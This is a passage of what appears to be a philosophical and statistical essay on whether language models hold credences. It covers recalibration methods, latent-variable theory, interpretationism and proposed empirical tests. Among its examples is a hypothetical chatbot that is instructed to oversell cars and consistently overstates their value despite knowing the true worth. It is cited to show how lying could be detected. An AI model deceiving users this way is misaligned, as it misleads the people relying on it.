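$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a\,\operatorname{logit}(p) + b$$

where the researcher fits both $a$ and $b$ to outcomes. Temperature scaling is the case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$, and extremising a pool means using an $a$ above 1. Contextual calibration sets $a = 1$ and takes $b$ from a content-free input, without using outcomes. The constant can change the model's answer. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.73, but 0.60 becomes 0.43, so a "yes" turns into a "no". Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction in a broad linear family that never changes the top answer.

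### Recalibration as a conversion of units

Perhaps recalibration only corrects the scale, like adjusting a thermometer that already ranks days correctly from cold to warm. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) takes this view of people's reports. It replaces each reported probability with how often the event happened when people gave that report, and argues that this separates the information in a judgment from distorted use of the probability scale.

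The analogy works only if the correction keeps a model's answers in the same order of confidence. It does for yes-or-no questions, but not always for questions with more options. Suppose a model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13, and those of another 0.55, 0.43, 0.01 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.42 and 0.46, so the model becomes more confident in its answer to the second question than in its answer to the first.

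Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, proved that if a person's original and corrected probabilities must both obey the laws of probability, then a correction that depends only on the original number can't change anything. Suppose exactly one of five events will happen, and someone gives each a probability of 0.2. Halving the log-odds turns each 0.2 into about 0.33, and the five then add up to about 1.67. Since all five get the same corrected value, the total stays at 1 only if the correction leaves 0.2 unchanged. A similar argument covers the other probabilities.

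A researcher can avoid the impossible total by applying the temperature to all five options together. But the result then depends on how the researcher lists the options, so the rescaling isn't a simple conversion of units. If a model gives Canberra 0.50 and two other cities 0.25 each, a temperature of 2 lowers Canberra to 0.41. If the researcher merges the other two cities into "another city", Canberra stays at 0.50.

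Kadane and Fischhoff accept that recalibration could work if the original numbers were only responses on a scale that looks like a probability scale, not actual probabilities. Language models may fit this description, since their direct and calculated probabilities often disagree. But then a researcher who calls recalibration a change of units must give up the claim that the raw answers are credences.

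Even then, a given reported probability would have to call for the same correction on every question. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so Kadane and Fischhoff point out that no single corrected value goes with each reported one.

### The calibrator's knowledge

Thermometer makers set the scale using melting ice and boiling water, whose temperatures are known. To calibrate a measure of credence the same way, a researcher would need a question on which they already knew the model's degree of belief. Outcomes show only how often the model is right.

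On a second view, recalibration adds knowledge that the model may not have. The model that gave 0.90 to the claim that red makes bulls angry had its probability corrected to 0.30 using a record of popular beliefs about animals. Using a record of general-knowledge claims, the corrected probability was 0.88. The difference comes entirely from the record, so the corrected probability belongs to the model and its calibrator together.

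Someone could reasonably reply that the model is less sure about popular beliefs than its output layer indicates, but we would need evidence of this in something else the model does.

### Which number do the model's choices follow?

On a third view, the model's credence is the number that guides its choices. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide data for testing this. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it answered 63.7% correctly. A temperature of 4.1 minimised the expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 separate questions, which left an ECE of 0.046. They then asked the first set again with an added option to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time.

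The corrected confidence predicted these abstentions better than the raw confidence did, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.153 against 0.063. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that calibration gives a better reading of the model's latent confidence. However, their regression used probabilities, and GPT-4o's raw probabilities probably bunch near 1. On a yes-or-no question, the corrected log-odds are the raw log-odds divided by 4.1, so a regression on log-odds would fit both equally well. With four options the two fits would differ somewhat, but much of the advantage may come from the choice of scale.

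A threshold stated as a probability is a stricter test, because the result depends on which number the model compares with the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain if it was less than a given percentage confident, and varied the percentage from 0 to 100. The table uses their fitted formula, in which question difficulty had only a minor effect.

| Corrected confidence | Threshold at which GPT-4o abstained half the time |
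|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 100% | 82% |

If GPT-4o had acted on its corrected confidence, the two columns would match, but it abstained more often than that confidence implies. Its raw confidence fits its choices even less well. When only two options are plausible, a corrected confidence of 80% corresponds to a raw one of 99.7%, which should lead GPT-4o to abstain even less often.

Kumaran and colleagues calculated how many points of threshold one point of corrected confidence offsets, which should be 1 for a model that follows the instruction exactly. It was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for a Qwen model, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma almost never abstained at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. A test based on choices is therefore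 as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as a test based on answer probabilities.

Caution could also come from the model's values. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes that different losses can explain the same choice if the probabilities differ. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and abstaining scores 0. An agent is then indifferent between answering and abstaining when its credence is $c/(1+c)$. If it is indifferent at a credence of 0.80, $c$ is 4, and if it is indifferent at 0.997, $c$ is about 330. The larger penalty seems less plausible, but the choice is consistent with either.

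A model's choices may not follow any single number. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, a confidence rating given in words helped predict abstention even after they accounted for the corrected probability, although the rating separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Similarly, the weaker models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* switched decisions at probabilities other than the thresholds they were instructed to use. Recalibration also can't add information that the number lacks. Patients with the same stated probability still share one after the correction, so any extra information that the decisions in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* carried about who was ill must remain after recalibration.

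### Where the correction sits

A global temperature adds one number to the model. The more a correction can vary with the question, the more of the final probability comes from the calibrator. Mattei and Loureiro describe methods in which a neural network chooses a temperature for each input. Even on yes-or-no questions, such a method can change which of two questions the model is more confident about. If the network chooses a temperature of 3 for one question, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.68, which is lower than a probability of 0.80 on another question that the network leaves unchanged. Tan, Hou and colleagues also trained a network to predict an offset for each question.

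A separate calibrator may not use the model's probabilities at all. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to read a question and a model's answer and predict whether the answer was right. They trained it on about 1,000 to 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and tested it on 12 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using four styles of prompt. No method was best in every setting, but the trained calibrators won more comparisons than the models' own probabilities, with or without Platt scaling. The trained calibrators' calibration stayed fairly stable as accuracy changed, while Platt-scaled probabilities were worse calibrated where accuracy was lower.

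One version of the calibrator takes the answers of several models as input, so its confidence in a Llama model's answer can fall because a Gemma model gave a different one. This is useful to someone who wants to know whether the answer is right, but the resulting number is not Llama's credence.

If calibration is done by changing the model's weights, no outside calibrator is needed. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (He, Long and Roy, 2024) is an early example that builds contextual calibration into the model. The researchers had GPT-4 write meaningless inputs and trained RoBERTa, a 2019 model, to give every label the same probability for them. They changed only the bias parameters, the constants added within each layer, which make up about 0.1% of the model. Without demonstrations, average accuracy over eight classification tasks was 44.3%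 for the original model, 51.1% when they corrected its outputs, and 54.0% after they changed the weights. They stopped after one batch of inputs because further training could lead the model to give the labels equal probabilities for every input. The new probabilities come directly from a model, but it is slightly different from the original, and the researchers still chose the uniform target.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, to state how likely its answer is to be wrong. They sampled several answers to each training question, measured how much the answers varied in meaning, and used Platt scaling to convert that variation into a probability of error. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for stating a number close to that probability. The table compares the trained model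 with the model before this training and with a version rewarded by the Brier score.

| Version | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions | ECE, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 |
| Platt-scaled target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 |

None of the training questions were mathematical, so the low error in mathematics suggests that the model learned more than corrections for particular subjects. It's less clear that the answer and the stated uncertainty belong to the same model, because the training adds a small set of extra weights that a user can switch on after the original model has written its answer. On the view that ownership depends on use, the stated number would belong to the model only if it also affected the model's other choices, such as whether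 to abstain.

### Post-training and the claim for temperature 1

Keeling and Street defend temperature 1 by appealing to how the model learned its probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that pretraining fits a distribution to text, and that only sampling at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens reproduces that distribution exactly.

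Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why the fitted probabilities also tend to match accuracy. If a model were 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence there would improve its log score. They argue that pretraining should already have made such easy improvements. Their argument requires that the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each answer. They sampled answers from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters at temperature 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, but models with further training and pretrained models that reasoned step by step were not.

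For such pretrained models, the weights already encode the error rate, and temperature 1 is arguably the model's own setting. But most people use models that have had further training, called post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The table shows the ECE of four of them.

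| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |

Across all six, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131, and the chat format raised ECE by another 0.027. When the prompt presented an answer as the model's own rather than the user's, the models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in it on average, depending on how the researchers asked. The researchers tested every answer option both ways, so the source of an option was no evidence about whether it was right.

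The reward used in training can explain much of the overconfidence. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding exact matches with rewarding a log score. Suppose one of two possible answers is right 60% of the time and the model gives it with probability $q$. If each exact match earns 1 point, the expected reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$, which is highest when $q = 1$. The expected log score is best at $q = 0.6$. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on opinion surveys and measured the distance (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between its answers and people's. Training with a log score cut the distance from 0.060 to 0.036, while rewarding exact matches raised it to 0.182.

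Developers usually limit how far post-training can move a model from its pretrained distribution. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) therefore describes the process as redistributing probability within that distribution. In an idealised case, this explains why one temperature can repair much of the damage. Suppose the pretrained model is calibrated, each right answer earns 1 point, and training subtracts a penalty of $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pretrained distribution. For a yes-or-no question with a pretrained probability of $p$, the best policy has log-odds of

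$$\operatorname{logit}(q) = \operatorname{logit}(p) + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

The table shows the result for $\beta = 0.1$.

| Pretrained probability | After post-training | After post-training, at temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.99999 | 0.92 |

Here the thermometer analogy works quite well, because a temperature of 5 nearly restores the model's probabilities from before post-training. Researchers could check this on open models by comparing the corrected probabilities with those of the pretrained version, question by question. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the systems that score answers during real post-training often favour confident ones whether or not they are right, and a temperature can't undo a preference for particular answers.

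After post-training, temperature 1 still gives the exact distribution that the weights produce, but that distribution is no longer one that training fitted to frequencies. Developers can change it again with further fine-tuning. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on simple mathematical distributions, and the models' samples then followed requested probabilities more closely, including for distributions not in the training data.

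## Is a fitted latent variable a real state of the model or a useful summary?

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number for each case and used it to predict a model's answers about that case. The number might correspond to a state of the model that causes the answers, or it might only summarise them, as a price index summarises thousands of prices without causing any of them.

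Psychologists have not settled the same dispute about intelligence and personality, which they also infer from patterns in people's answers. According to Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024), a prize-winning personality psychologist compared latent variables to the Easter bunny.

### Does estimating a credence assume that it exists?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, distinguish three views of what a latent variable is. Applied to the three Canberra wordings, whose pooled answer was 0.73, the views are:

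- **Realist:** the model has a credence whether or not anyone asks about it, and 0.73 is an estimate of it.
- **Constructivist:** the credence is an idea that researchers use to organise the answers, and it need not exist apart from them.
- **Operationalist:** the credence simply is 0.73, the result of asking these three wordings and averaging.

Borsboom and colleagues argue that the standard statistical model makes sense only on the realist view. Under operationalism, every test has its own latent variable, so a test made of the first and second Canberra wordings would measure one credence, and a test made of the second and third would measure another. Nobody could then state the hypothesis that all three wordings measure the same thing, which is what the one-number model is meant to express.

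Their argument against constructivism starts from the model's allowance for error. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. The model gives a probability that Jane is nonetheless more intelligent, which is meaningful only if there is a fact about which of them is. Likewise, a margin of error around 0.73 makes sense only if there is a true value.

A constructivist could reply that assuming a model is true means only assuming that it fits the data. But different models can fit the same data equally well. A model with two correlated latent variables, for example, may fit as well as a model with only one. On this reading, a researcher who estimated the correlation between the two variables would in effect be assuming that there was only one. Borsboom and colleagues find this unenlightening, but they leave open whether a constructivist could make sense of it.

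Borsboom and colleagues' argument shows what researchers commit themselves to when they use a latent variable model, but not that the commitment is correct. They cite Suppes and Zanotti's proof as one reason why a good fit doesn't establish that a latent variable exists.

A good fit also may not show whether the latent variable is continuous or a set of distinct types. If we look only at averages, variances and correlations, we can't distinguish a factor model with five continuous dimensions from a model that sorts people into six types, or a one-factor model from a two-type model.

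Suppose a language model merely classifies half of the patients as ill and half as well. The log-odds of its answers average +1 for the first group and −1 for the second, plus random error with a variance of 1. The log-odds from any two prompts then have a correlation of 0.5. A graded credence with a variance of 1 across patients gives the same correlation, so the one-factor model fits both cases, although only the second involves degrees of belief. Smolin and Wilder's method is less likely to confuse the two because it also uses the shape of the distribution of stated probabilities, in which two types of patient should appear as two peaks.

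### Is an average over prompts a cause or a summary?

Borsboom and colleagues also distinguish two ways a latent variable can relate to its indicators. In a reflective model, the latent variable causes the indicators. A dominant personality, for example, is supposed to make people more likely to agree that they would make a good military leader and that they try to control others. In a formative model, the indicators make up the latent variable. Sociologists calculate socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise raises a person's status, not the other way around.

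| | Reflective model | Formative model |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, in its simplest form | $x_j = \lambda_j\theta + e_j$ | $\eta = \sum_j w_j x_j$ |
| Effect of dropping an indicator | A less precise estimate of the same quantity | A different quantity |
| Where the weights come from | How strongly and how precisely each indicator responds to $\theta$ | The researcher's choice, or success in predicting something else |
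| Must the indicators correlate? | Yes, if they all respond to $\theta$ | No |

Without further evidence, a plain average over prompts is a formative quantity. Averaging the log-odds of the three Canberra answers gives 1.00. A researcher could also average the log-odds of one answer about Canberra, one about a patient's kidneys and one about tomorrow's weather, but the result would not measure any credence. Borsboom (2006) makes a similar point about principal components, which are weighted scores that psychologists often interpret as latent variables. The responses "cause" such a score as marks on single questions cause a total mark.

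The same average may still estimate a common cause if the reflective model is true, and some weights would then give a better estimate than others. Suppose we knew that the first Canberra wording had errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds and that the other two had errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. The best estimate would give the first wording two-thirds of the weight, and the pooled probability would be 0.68 instead of 0.73. On the formative reading, 0.68 and 0.73 are two summaries, and neither is more accurate.

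Researchers sometimes define the quantity they want to measure as the average of repeated measurements. In classical test theory, a person's true score is the average score they would get over infinitely many repetitions of a test. Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, calls this an operationalist concept.

A model's average answer over all wordings is a true score in this sense, and so is the "true response distribution" that Cox and colleagues seek for the meaning of a question. If we define credence this way, the errors average to zero by definition, and the credence-plus-error equation holds for any system, including a random number generator.

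### Differences between cases and the process behind one answer

Even a realist has to be careful about what the latent variable explains. Borsboom and colleagues accept that differences in intelligence between people can cause differences in their test scores, but deny that a model fitted to those differences describes what happens in any one person.

Their example is Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the question, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but intelligence does not appear as a separate step.

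Borsboom and colleagues simulated people whose answers followed different structures, with one factor for some people and two or more for others. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences between people very well. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the cases are patients and games instead of people, so the latent credence describes how a language model's answers about one patient differ from its answers about another. The language model might judge one patient by weighing age against a blood test and another by resemblance to a typical case, without calculating a credence for either.

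Even when a fitted formula matches the data well, its probabilities can also be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose it predicts that a language model will recommend a test for 70% of patients at some level of credence. The model might recommend the test for each of these patients in 70% of runs. Or it might always recommend it for seven in ten of them and never for the rest, in which case something other than the credence determines which patients get the recommendation.

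Psychologists cannot tell whether a latent variable fitted to a person's answers is a real state or a useful summary, because they would have to ask the same person the same question repeatedly, with "intermediate brainwashing" to erase the memory of earlier answers. With a language model, a researcher can repeat the question in a new conversation.

Weinberger objected that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within the individual. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits the objection with making explicit the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. For language models, this means examining how the answers about a single case are produced as well as the differences between cases.

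### Credences as mental states

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers attribute credences to language models, they generally mean it literally. "The model is 75% confident" is generally not shorthand for a token probability, because researchers also attribute confidence in propositions that have nothing to do with tokens. Nor is it generally shorthand for any well-calibrated number they can extract, because many researchers say they want honest models. A model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person, so someone who wants honesty needs to know the model's own confidence.

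Keeling and Street take a mentalist view of credence, as a psychological state that, together with an agent's preferences, causes its behaviour. They reject the behaviourist view common in economics, on which a credence is a construct that we derive from consistent choices. Their reasons are that researchers mostly cite reported confidence and answer frequencies rather than choices, and that a mere construct would give no insight into how a model processes information. The first reason applies less to Smolin and Wilder's later study, in which 13 of the 16 outputs are decisions.

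Their second claim is that such states plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive. The main argument is an inference to the best explanation. Some models can navigate a simulated environment through text commands and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns that the model has learned from language.

Researchers have also trained small networks, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true, and the probes do better than chance. Keeling and Street reply that a probe could succeed by detecting something other than belief, such as desires that happen to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, as credences do.

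Keeling and Street's third claim is that present techniques may fail to track credences even if models have them. Estimating credence from answer probabilities, for instance, requires a principle that connects the probability of a word to confidence in a proposition. Equating credence with the probability of "Yes" ignores other affirmative words, such as "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative words and rescaling against the negative ones still leaves out "perhaps" and "probably", which also express attitudes to the proposition. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

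A latent-variable model avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't equate credence with any one output. But some output still has to set the scale, as the stated probability does in Smolin and Wilder's model.

For a mentalist, a successful fit strengthens the case that a real credence is the best explanation, but does not settle it. A credence that the model draws on for every decision would explain why one number predicts them all. Thomson's overlapping causes would also explain it, but then no single state would underlie all the decisions.

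*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies Borsboom and colleagues' theory of validity to language models. Under that theory, similarly, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in the attribute cause changes in the scores.

Changing the model gives more direct evidence about causes than fitting its answers does. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained ten open models on the immediate reactions that stem from one core belief. The models' choices then shifted towards that belief at every other level of cognition measured. When the models played roles not used in training, the shift was 44% to 88% as large.

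A reflective model predicts this spread, since changing a common cause should change all its effects. But some spread would also be expected if the responses only had overlapping causes, because training on one kind of response alters elements that other kinds use. The study also concerned broad core beliefs, not degrees of confidence in particular claims.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationists, following the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that makes sense as rational given those beliefs and desires. Dennett wrote, in a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), that any system whose behaviour we can predict well on this basis is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Lederman and Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that the view requires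 only patterns in the system's behaviour as a whole, not a particular internal state for each belief.

Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply this view to language models. In the version quoted by Smolin and Wilder, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. According to *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026), Goldstein and Lederman choose between competing hypotheses by their combined accuracy, precision and tractability. A complete simulation of the network would predict a model's answers most accurately, but it is not tractable. "The model thinks the patient may be ill" is tractable but imprecise, while "the model has a credence of 0.2 that the patient is ill" does reasonably well on all three criteria.

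On this view, having a credence consists in showing the fitted pattern across a wide enough range of cases, so a successful fit can be more than evidence of a hidden state. But the fit must predict behaviour by assuming that the model is rational. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, points out that systems can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that we can rationalise any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences.

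Smolin and Wilder's main formula only partly meets this standard. It fits two free parameters to each decision prompt, or 26 for the 13 decisions, so it can fit a model whose threshold is far from the one in the instruction. Their version that takes the threshold from the instruction is closer to what interpretationists require, but it predicted the weaker models' decisions much less well.

Interpretationism also offers a reply to Borsboom and colleagues. On this view, a credence is a pattern in the model's behaviour, not a hidden cause. A researcher who infers one from 16 outputs can still be wrong, because a different credence might make better sense of everything the model would do in other situations.

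Critics can accept that the pattern exists but deny that it is a belief. The philosopher David Chalmers calls states that meet the interpretationist standard "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether they are real beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) examines both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argues that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation. Anyone who requires both for belief would count a latent-variable fit as evidence about dispositions only. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods for finding beliefs inside a model are too fragile, and that interpretation should start from behaviour.

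### Whose credence would it be?

A fitted credence might also belong to a character the model is playing. Berger and Dung call this the simulator view, which Shanahan and colleagues put forward in 2023. We can explain why Hamlet kills Polonius by citing Hamlet's beliefs, without attributing those beliefs to the actor.

In one of Shanahan and colleagues' examples, someone instructs a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth, although the model's weights encode the true values. If a researcher asked this chatbot 16 questions about whether a car is worth its price, the answers might all fit a single high credence that it is. That credence would describe the salesman the model is playing, which may not match the model's own state.

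In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider which entity would have a mind if any did. Their strongest candidates are a single running instance of a model, a persona within one instance, and a persona that belongs to the model as a whole.

What a prompt ensemble measures depends on whether the believer is a single instance of the model or a persona that spans conversations. Suppose a researcher puts ten wordings of a question to a model in ten separate conversations. If each instance is its own believer, the average answer resembles an average over ten people with identical educations, and it may be that none of them holds the average credence. If the believer is the persona, the ten answers can be ten measurements of one credence.

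*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, notes that studies of models' psychological structure usually treat one or more models under varied prompts as a population. Smolin and Wilder instead treat the prompts as measurements of a single belief, though they found that outputs usually agree better within one line of reasoning than across several. A persistent credence and a separate credence for each instance could both be useful descriptions, for different purposes.

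### Claiming only that the number predicts

An instrumental reading avoids these questions. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether interpretationism is right about the nature of belief and ask only whether the concept of belief helps an observer predict what a model will do. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, likewise propose measuring stable tendencies in AI agents, such as calibration and suggestibility, without assuming that the agents have minds. On this reading, a successful fit fully supports the claim, at least for the kinds of prompts and cases tested.

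Borsboom and colleagues object that instrumentalism doesn't explain why the predictions work and gives no principled reason to weight the responses one way rather than another. An instrumentalist can answer the second objection by choosing the weights that best predict answers outside the fitted data. But the best weights for predicting screening decisions may differ from the best weights for predicting bets. The instrumentalist would then have two numbers for the same patient and no reason to call either the model's credence.

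The instrumental reading is enough for a hospital that wants to predict a model's screening decisions, but not for someone who wants to know whether a model is lying, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes. If the car-selling chatbot consistently overstates cars' values, the number that best predicts its answers will be inflated too. A mentalist could look for a different estimate inside the model, and an interpretationist could check how it values the same car when it isn't trying to sell it.

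## What evidence would separate a latent credence from the effect of averaging?

Suppose a researcher writes two families of prompts for the same yes-or-no question, each with many wordings. One family asks the question directly, and the other presents a statement for the model to label true or false. Two hypothetical models answer every prompt.

| | Answers to direct questions | Answers to true-or-false statements | Average of all answers |
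|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Half 0.9, half 0.5 | Half 0.9, half 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Model B | All 0.9 | All 0.5 | 0.7 |

If the event happens, the answers have an average Brier score of 0.13 and the pooled 0.7 scores 0.09. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.53 and 0.49. Pooling improves the score by 0.04 for both models because the improvement equals the variance of the answers, which is the same for both. But Model A's two prompt families each average 0.7, while Model B's average 0.9 for direct questions and 0.5 for the other family. A researcher who had written only direct questions would have put Model B's credence at 0.9, and adding more direct questions would not have changed that estimate.

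Several other tests can also give different results for the two hypotheses.

| Test | If the prompts measure one credence | If averaging only cancels variation |
|---|---|---|
| Two families of equivalent prompts | Their averages rise and fall together across questions, almost perfectly | They may keep disagreeing, however many wordings each family has |
| Control ensemble of different models | One model's families share more with each other than with other models | They share no more than different models do |
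| Logically related questions | Incoherence vanishes as wording errors cancel | Incoherence shrinks, but part of it may persist |
| Internal states | Changing one state moves all the related answers | Different prompts depend on different states |

### Do separate prompt families agree?

A single question is not enough, because Model B might have a credence of 0.7 that direct-question prompts always shift up and statement prompts always shift down. A researcher therefore needs many questions, since a shift that is the same for every question does not affect the correlation between the two prompt families' averages.

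Let $V_c$ be the variance of the credence across questions, on the log-odds scale. Let $V_f$ be the variance of a component specific to each combination of question and family, and $V_e$ the variance of the errors from single wordings. If each family has $n$ wordings, the correlation between the families' averages is

$$r_n = \frac{V_c}{V_c + V_f + V_e/n}$$

The table shows two cases with $V_c = 1$.

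| Wordings in each family | $V_f = 0$, $V_e = 1$ | $V_f = 0.5$, $V_e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

With one wording per family, the two cases look identical. With ten they are easy to tell apart.

Most published comparisons use only one wording of each kind. In an example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 at 3%, but answered 10% when asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures". The difference may be random error or a lasting effect of the kind of wording.

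Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared formats more systematically. For 160 texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three, they asked two models whether each label applied and which of the three applied. The models were Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, whose probabilities they read from its first output token. Probabilities for the same label differed between the yes-or-no and multiple-choice formats by an average of 0.09 for Jev and 0.13 for Qwen. Jev's answers to identical requests differed by only 0.012, so run-to-run noise does not explain its gap. But each format had only one wording, so the gap could still disappear when averaged over many wordings.

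In the closest existing version of the family test, Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions under a way of stating thresholds that they had held out.

### Controls built from different models

Two prompt families can agree without sharing a credence, because both track the truth or the same common opinions. Different models agree for this reason too. Across 480 statements, each a claim that a label applies, Jev's probabilities and Qwen's had a rank correlation of 0.87. A similar correlation between two prompt families in one model would be weak evidence that they measure something particular to that model.

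A control ensemble makes the comparison explicit. The researcher puts the same prompts to several models of similar accuracy and asks whether one model's families have more in common than the other models' answers can explain. Suppose two families correlate at 0.90 and each correlates at 0.87 with another model's pooled answer. The correlation that remains after removing what the other model's answer predicts is

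$$\frac{0.90 - 0.87^2}{1 - 0.87^2} = 0.59$$

This would be substantial evidence of something specific to the model. If the families correlated at 0.76 instead, almost nothing would remain.

Questions that a model gets wrong are especially useful because models seldom share consistent mistakes. If both prompt families lead one model to the same unusual error, common knowledge is a poor explanation for the agreement. No published study appears to have run this control on prompt families.

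### Noise cancellation

Logic links the probabilities of different events, so a researcher can also test whether a model's answers to different questions fit together. For any two events A and B,

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, worked out what happens to such identities when random error distorts coherent probabilities. They assume that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and misread each case with a small probability $d$. If the true share of cases is $P$, the average estimate is

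$$P(1-d) + (1-P)d = d + (1-2d)P$$

The table shows an example with $d = 0.1$.

| Event | Underlying probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| B but not A | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Most of the estimates are biased towards 0.5, yet P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.50 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.66 = 0. Each estimate contains one $d$, and these cancel because the identity adds two estimates and subtracts two. The bias remains when an identity adds and subtracts different numbers of estimates. For example, P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) should also be zero, but the estimates give 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10, which is $d$.

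In two experiments with people, the balanced expressions were very close to zero, and those with one surplus term had a roughly constant bias. Costello and Watts argue that if people relied on rules of thumb, there would be no reason for the biases to cancel so neatly, so their judgments must rest on coherent probabilities. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, accept several of their points but cite later experiments to dispute that the model explains the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more probable than A alone.

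If language models behaved this way, the average answer over prompts for "A or B" would settle at 0.66 instead of the credence, 0.70. But a researcher could use the surplus-term identity to find $d$, then undo the distortion by calculating (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.70. Unlike Platt scaling, this correction doesn't require known outcomes.

Passing the balanced test is weak evidence by itself. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything passes. So does someone who estimates both "A and B" and "A or B" by averaging the probabilities of A and B. In the example, both estimates would be 0.45, and 0.50 + 0.40 − 0.45 − 0.45 is zero, even though "A and B" gets a higher estimate than B.

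### The identities in language models

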